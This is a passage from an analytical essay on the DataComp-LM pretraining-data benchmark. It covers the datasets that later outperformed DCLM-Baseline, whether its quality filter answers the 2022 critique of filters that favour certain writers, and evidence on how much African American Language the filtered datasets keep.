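Researchers still use DataComp-LM to test ways of selecting data. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), which examines whether links between websites can guide that selection, reports experiments run entirely in the official framework. The original team had found PageRank unhelpful. When they divided web pages into fifths by PageRank score, every fifth did worse than a random sample. The 2025 version of *DataComp-LM* also lists Olmo 2, a later generation of AI2's open models, among the projects that built on its benchmark or curation methods.

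Others have adapted the classifier. For a comparison, *AutoData* (2026) kept the classifier's positive training examples but took new negative ones from ClimbMix, the corpus being filtered. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA combined it with two classifiers that grade educational value. They gave each page the highest of its three scores, so a page needed to do well on only one.

Su and colleagues wanted a larger dataset because DCLM-Baseline's strict cutoff leaves too little text for very long training runs. Their full dataset, Nemotron-CC, has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of real text, over four times as many as DCLM-Baseline. Training on it gave almost the same MMLU score as training on DCLM-Baseline (53.0% against 53.4%). Training on a smaller, high-quality subset gave 59.0%, but nearly half of that subset is synthetic. It includes questions and answers that a language model wrote from web pages,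 which may be especially good preparation for MMLU.

### What has beaten DCLM-Baseline

Several newer datasets and methods have outperformed DCLM-Baseline. Each row below compares models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, but the rows use different tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Successor | Model and training tokens | Test average | DCLM-Baseline | Successor's score |
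|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 8B, 1 trillion | 10 tasks | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| REWIRE | 7B, 138 billion | CORE | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| BETR | 7B, 1.4 trillion | 10 tasks | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| Darwin-CC | 3B, 500 billion | 18 tasks | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| FLUX | 3B, 60 billion | 9 tasks | 50.5 | 51.9 |

REWIRE recovers text that a filter would discard. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter language model rewrite every document in a pool of web text. They filtered the rewritten versions with a classifier trained on DataComp-LM's positive examples and mixed the best of them with the best original pages. About 82% of the added text came from documents that would otherwise have been discarded. At the 7B scale, MMLU scores rose from 32.6% to 44.7%.

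A shortage of good text explains little of the gain from adding rewritten text. The experiment simulated a shortage by repeating the filtered pages four times, which might have put DCLM-Baseline at a disadvantage, but doubling the supply of original text raised CORE by only 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for adding rewritten text. The gain also depended on the proportions: at the 3B scale, an even mix gained 0.2 points, and a 60–40 mix in favor of original text gained 1.3. *RePro* (2025) later doubled REWIRE's gains with a much smaller rewriting model trained to stay faithful to the source.

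BETR, short for benchmark-targeted ranking, makes explicit an aim that was only implicit in DataComp-LM. The original team found its reference text by trying candidates and checking the resulting models against benchmarks. BETR's developers select pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, in three steps:

1. They convert benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web pages into vectors that represent their meaning.
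2. Each question ranks the sampled pages by similarity, and a page's score is its best rank from any question.
3. They train a fastText classifier to recognize the top 10% of the sample, then apply it to the full pool.

BETR used questions from the benchmarks' training sets, and the developers removed from DataComp-LM's web pool text that overlapped with the test questions. BETR needed about half as much computing as DCLM-Baseline, and about a fifth as much as unfiltered text, to reach the same score on the ten targeted tasks.

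On 39 other tasks, though, BETR scored 44.2 and DCLM-Baseline scored 46.3. When the developers targeted those 39 tasks with BETR, it roughly tied with DCLM-Baseline on both groups of tasks, even though only 32% of the documents the two methods selected were the same. Quite different selections can apparently produce equally good models, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale of quality.

BETR's results also suggest that the best cutoff depends on the size of the training run. Its developers found that keeping the top 3% worked best at 10²⁰ operations and estimated that the top 30% would be best at 10²³. DataComp-LM's choice of 10% for a run of 5.7 × 10²¹ operations fits this trend. But the team's 2.6-trillion-token model took about 10²³ operations, so its filter may have been too strict. This is tentative, because the trend comes from BETR's scores and DataComp-LM used a different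 classifier.

The two 2026 datasets in the table, Darwin-CC and FLUX, lead DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 and 1.4 points. Darwin-CC, described in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), was cleaned using strategies that an AI system developed through repeated trial and revision. DCLM-Baseline came second to it, ahead of FineWeb-Edu and the newer Ultra-FineWeb. *FLUX* (2026) reports that its dataset keeps more of the original web text and beats DCLM-Baseline on seven of nine tasks, though the two are almost equal on MMLU (32.1% against 32.0%).

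Such gains could mean that a model trained on better data learns more in the end, or only that it learns faster. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, argue that curation can raise a model's final performance only if developers want it to do well on something other than the kind of text in the uncurated training set. Otherwise, curation can only save time. DataComp-LM stops every run at a fixed number of tokens, so its scores alone don't show which effect occurred.

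## Does DataComp-LM answer the 2022 critique or conflict with it?

DataComp-LM does much of what the 2022 study recommended to curators. Its developers published their data and methods, stated a goal and tested their choices against it. But they did not check whose writing their filter removes, which was the study's main concern.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a filter can raise test scores and also favor writing from wealthy districts. In 2022, Gururangan and his coauthors measured whose writing a filter favors, without training any language models. The DataComp-LM team trained models on filtered data and measured their scores, but collected no data on the writers. Any conflict is about what curators should do and what they mean by "quality".

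### The case that it answers the critique

Gururangan and colleagues asked for "better transparency and justification" when developers include or exclude text. They also called for closer study of what filters remove. DataComp-LM is far more transparent than GPT-3, whose filter outsiders had to rebuild from a short description. Anyone can download DataComp-LM's classifier, its code and the raw pool, which is especially useful to critics because it contains the rejected pages. The DataComp-LM team also filled in a 59-question datasheet, a standard form for documenting a dataset. The 2022 team had published a datasheet for its school newspaper data.

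DataComp-LM also justifies its selection by the scores of the resulting models. Its results undercut the assumption, which the 2022 study criticized, that books, Wikipedia and popular links are the best examples of good text.

An essay on Stanford's computer science website, *What is data quality?* (2024), defends this way of choosing. It defines high-quality data as data that suits the tasks people will use the model for. This is close to the 2022 study's view that the right language ideology depends on the goals of the work. DataComp-LM's goal is unusually explicit because the team published all 53 tasks.

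### The case for conflict

The new reference text also comes from a narrow range of sources. One is the Reddit forum ELI5, and the 2022 study cited Reddit's user base as a reason for concern about OpenWebText. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. Reddit users only chose which pages to link to for OpenWebText, but they wrote the ELI5 text themselves. The figures are old and describe Reddit as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to who writes on ELI5.

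The other source, OpenHermes 2.5, consists partly of text from OpenAI's models, as *DataComp-LM* acknowledges in a note on licensing. Anyone can read these examples, but outsiders can't inspect the data and training choices behind those models, so the open filter's standard for selecting text comes partly from closed systems.

A narrow source of reference text doesn't necessarily give a classifier the same slant as GPT-3's filter. The GPT-3 replica penalized "I" and "you", but people explaining something on a forum often address the reader directly. DataComp-LM's classifier might therefore rate a student's personal column higher than GPT-3's filter did, or lower if the column explains nothing. The reference text alone isn't enough to tell which.

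*DataComp-LM* does not report running the 2022 audit on its new classifier. Doing so would help, and scoring the school articles with fastText would take little computing. Outsiders would have to collect the newspapers again, because Gururangan's team withheld the raw text to protect the privacy of students, many of them minors. The team released the replica filter and its code.

DataComp-LM's strict 10% cutoff could also magnify small differences between groups. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average 0.3 standard deviations lower. A cutoff that admits half of the higher-scoring group's pages admits 38% of the other group's, a rate about a quarter lower. A cutoff that admits 10% of the higher-scoring group's pages admits only 5.7% of the other group's, a rate over 40% lower.

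A looser filter might therefore be fairer, but looser cutoffs also lowered DataComp-LM's CORE score. However, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that classifier-based filtering improves task scores without necessarily making a model better at predicting the high-quality reference text. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from discarding poor pages. If so, curators may be able to keep much of that benefit without requiring pages to match one style of writing so closely.

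### Does the stated goal justify the selection?

A stated goal justifies a filter only as far as the tests represent the uses that matter. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Data Caricatures*, a study of African American Language, which is a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans speak. They argue that benchmarks drive data curation and are unlikely to contain this variety, so developers may have little incentive to keep it in training data. Their examples, both used in DataComp-LM, are HellaSwag, which draws on video captions, and MMLU, which draws on academic exams.

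If no test contains a dialect, a curator can discard all the text in that dialect and the scores won't show the harm. Adding one test may not prevent this. Suppose one of CORE's 22 tasks measured understanding of a dialect, and a filter lowered that score by 11 points while raising the other 21 by one point each. The average would still rise by about 0.5 points, so the filter would look like an improvement. A benchmark would need to report the dialect score separately, or set a minimum for it, to protect the dialect's speakers.

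Defenders of DataComp-LM can reply that its tests can be replaced. BETR showed that developers can select pages to suit chosen tasks, so researchers who want models to understand African American Language could write suitable tests and search the same public pool. This is a good defense of DataComp-LM as a tool, but a weaker one of DCLM-Baseline, because anyone who downloads that finished dataset gets a selection that reflects the original tests.

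DataComp-LM's goal is therefore a reasonable justification when the purpose is to compare curation methods on exam questions and reading comprehension, but a model for the general public has to handle much more. Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2022 that deployed systems would encounter language that is less formal or less carefully edited but "no less high quality", and essential to the people who use it.

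### Can people pick out useful training text?

Human judgment is one alternative to benchmark scores. The *DataComp-LM* team asked 16 English-speaking AI graduate students and professors to label 499 random web pages as good or bad for training a language model. The pages had already passed the hand-written rules and deduplication. Three volunteers judged each page, and the majority decided its label.

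The volunteers often disagreed. Their average agreement was 71%, compared with 50% for coin flips. All three gave the same label to 281 pages (56%), compared with 25% for coin flips.

The team then used ROC-AUC to measure how well various filters matched these labels. ROC-AUC is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen "good" page a higher score than a randomly chosen "bad" one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect filter would reach 100%.

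AskLLM, which asks a language model to rate each page, agreed with people most often, about 82% of the time. But a model trained on the pages it selected scored about 28.5 on CORE, while several fastText filters produced models that scored above 31. The best and worst fastText filters both agreed with people about 73% of the time, so agreement with people did not distinguish them. On individual tasks, models trained with filters that agreed more with people tended to do slightly better on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, and worse on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension.

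The team concludes that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents, a reasonable inference for these judges and this score. It also suggests that human curators might choose too narrow a range of text, but this is a guess, because the team did not train a model on pages chosen by people.

Some of the mismatch may reflect different aims rather than poor judgment. The organizers gave the volunteers a list of the evaluation tasks and encouraged them to consult it, so the volunteers were partly predicting benchmark performance. But the instructions also told them to consider whether a page would help with open-ended requests, such as writing a poem, and whether it contained personal information or vulgar language. CORE does not reward a filter for removing private details.

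The examples in the instructions show how much a judgment of quality depends on the purpose. They include a noodle recipe as good text and a page about a prayer line run by the women's ministry of a Filipino church in California as bad text. The church page is mostly phone numbers, schedules and links, so a model would probably learn little about language from it, but members of that church may find it more useful than the recipe.

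None of this shows whose judgment ought to count. Sixteen AI specialists are a narrow group, and the experiment was about what helps a model, not what a community would want a model to understand. Relying on benchmark scores still involves human judgment, since people chose the benchmarks.

### What the team reports about social effects

*DataComp-LM* lists fairness, multilinguality and safety as important areas for future expansion. Its 53 tasks do include BBQ, which tests whether social biases affect a model's answers, and Winogender, which tests for gender stereotypes in the choice of pronouns. But neither counts toward the CORE score.

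An appendix compares the team's model with three others of similar size, all now outdated, on two toxicity benchmarks. CivilComments measures how accurately a model identifies toxic comments, and RealToxicityPrompts measures how often it produces toxic text.

| Model | CivilComments (higher is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | BBQ (higher is better) | Winogender (higher is better) |
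|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

The team judges the model's bias and toxicity to be similar to the others', except that it is weak at identifying toxic comments. The table supports this, but the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. The four models differ in both training data and amount of training, and none was trained on the same web text without the classifier. The tests also do not answer the 2022 question, because a model can avoid toxic output and still understand some groups' writing poorly.

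The datasheet acknowledges some of these limits. It says DCLM-Baseline does not represent the full pool, because the team deliberately removed text it considered low quality. It also warns that the data contain society's biases and stereotypes, and advises against using the datasets or models in production or for decisions about individuals.

The raw pool also does not identify subpopulations because, according to the datasheet, it is unclear how to define them in web text. This is difficult, but auditors can work with a sample. The 2022 study linked newspapers to places, and the *AboutMe* audit used website owners' descriptions of themselves. The datasheet proposes the pool as a resource for sociological research on bias in communication.

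### How much African American Language do the datasets contain?

The most direct evidence on DataComp-LM comes from Deas and colleagues, who searched 12 open training corpora for African American Language. They used a classifier fitted to Twitter posts to find documents in which this was the most likely variety of English. For the largest corpora, including DCLM-Baseline, they searched a random sample of about 250 gigabytes. These are some of their results:

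| Corpus | Documents labeled African American Language |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering | 0.18% |

In DCLM-Baseline, the detector flagged 11,673 of 105 million documents, or about one in 9,000. It flagged roughly ten times that share in RefinedWeb, which is the most telling comparison because the DataComp-LM team adopted RefinedWeb's hand-written rules and then added a classifier. The classifier may have caused much of the difference, but the two teams also extracted text and removed duplicates differently, so the comparison can't prove it.

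The detector is also unreliable. Three native speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics or language technology checked a sample of the texts it had flagged in C4. They found recognizable features of the variety in 45% of the texts the detector had given a probability of 50% to 60%, and in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A good quality filter should remove such lists, so some of the gap between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline may be harmless.

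Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly, including DataComp-LM's classifier and several alternatives its team had tried. They took equal numbers of African American Language and White Mainstream English texts from RedPajama-v2, using only texts that the detector had labeled with at least 80% probability. Thirteen of the 16 filters favored White Mainstream English in their average scores.

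That count doesn't show how DataComp-LM's classifier behaved. The authors name two of the three exceptions in their discussion, and both had been trained on Wikipedia. This is surprising because the 2022 study raised concerns about Wikipedia as reference text. One possible explanation is that lists of musicians' names resemble encyclopedia articles about music.

The test is good evidence that filters treat the two sets of web pages differently, but weaker evidence that they penalize the dialect itself. The texts labeled African American Language were about a third shorter on average, and some filters favor longer documents. Also, if the detector is as unreliable on RedPajama-v2 as it was on C4, most of those texts did not contain the dialect.

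Another experiment used more reliable examples of the variety. Eleven of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of natural speech than to hip-hop lyrics or tweets. But such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect how well the variety is represented more than the choice of filter does. If they are right, the variety would be scarce in a dataset made only from web pages, even with a perfectly fair classifier.

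Some filtering rules have a clearer effect. C4's developers removed pages containing words on a block list, which eliminated about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labeled African American Language. DCLM-Baseline's developers checked for banned words in web addresses rather than in the text of pages, which probably avoids some of this harm.

More text in a dialect is not automatically better, though. The native speakers judged about half of the C4 texts with features of African American Language unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the style. Deas and colleagues warn that adding such text could teach models a caricature, and that collecting more genuine text without a community's consent could threaten people's privacy. They recommend involving speakers in curation and including language variation in benchmarks.

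### What has Gururangan said since 2022?

Gururangan still held the critique in 2024, the year DataComp-LM appeared. In the abstract of a dissertation completed that year, Gururangan argues that training corpora favor text from society's most powerful authors, and blames many of language models' problems, including high costs, legal risks and harmful behavior, on a centralized and uniform treatment of data. The proposed remedy includes customizing models for new varieties of language.

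That remedy differs in emphasis from DataComp-LM's single ranking of training sets, but the two are compatible in practice. Someone building a model for a particular community also needs to compare training sets fairly, and could do so using the training code Gururangan worked on with different tests.

Gururangan does not appear to have commented publicly on how the critique and the benchmark fit together. *DataComp-LM* does not discuss the question either, and its 2025 version still does not cite the 2022 study. It does cite other work that Gururangan co-wrote, including RealToxicityPrompts and a 2021 paper on the weaknesses of human evaluation. The missing citation is notable because Gururangan and Zettlemoyer co-wrote both the 2022 study and the benchmark paper, but it does not show what either of them thinks or that either has changed their mind.
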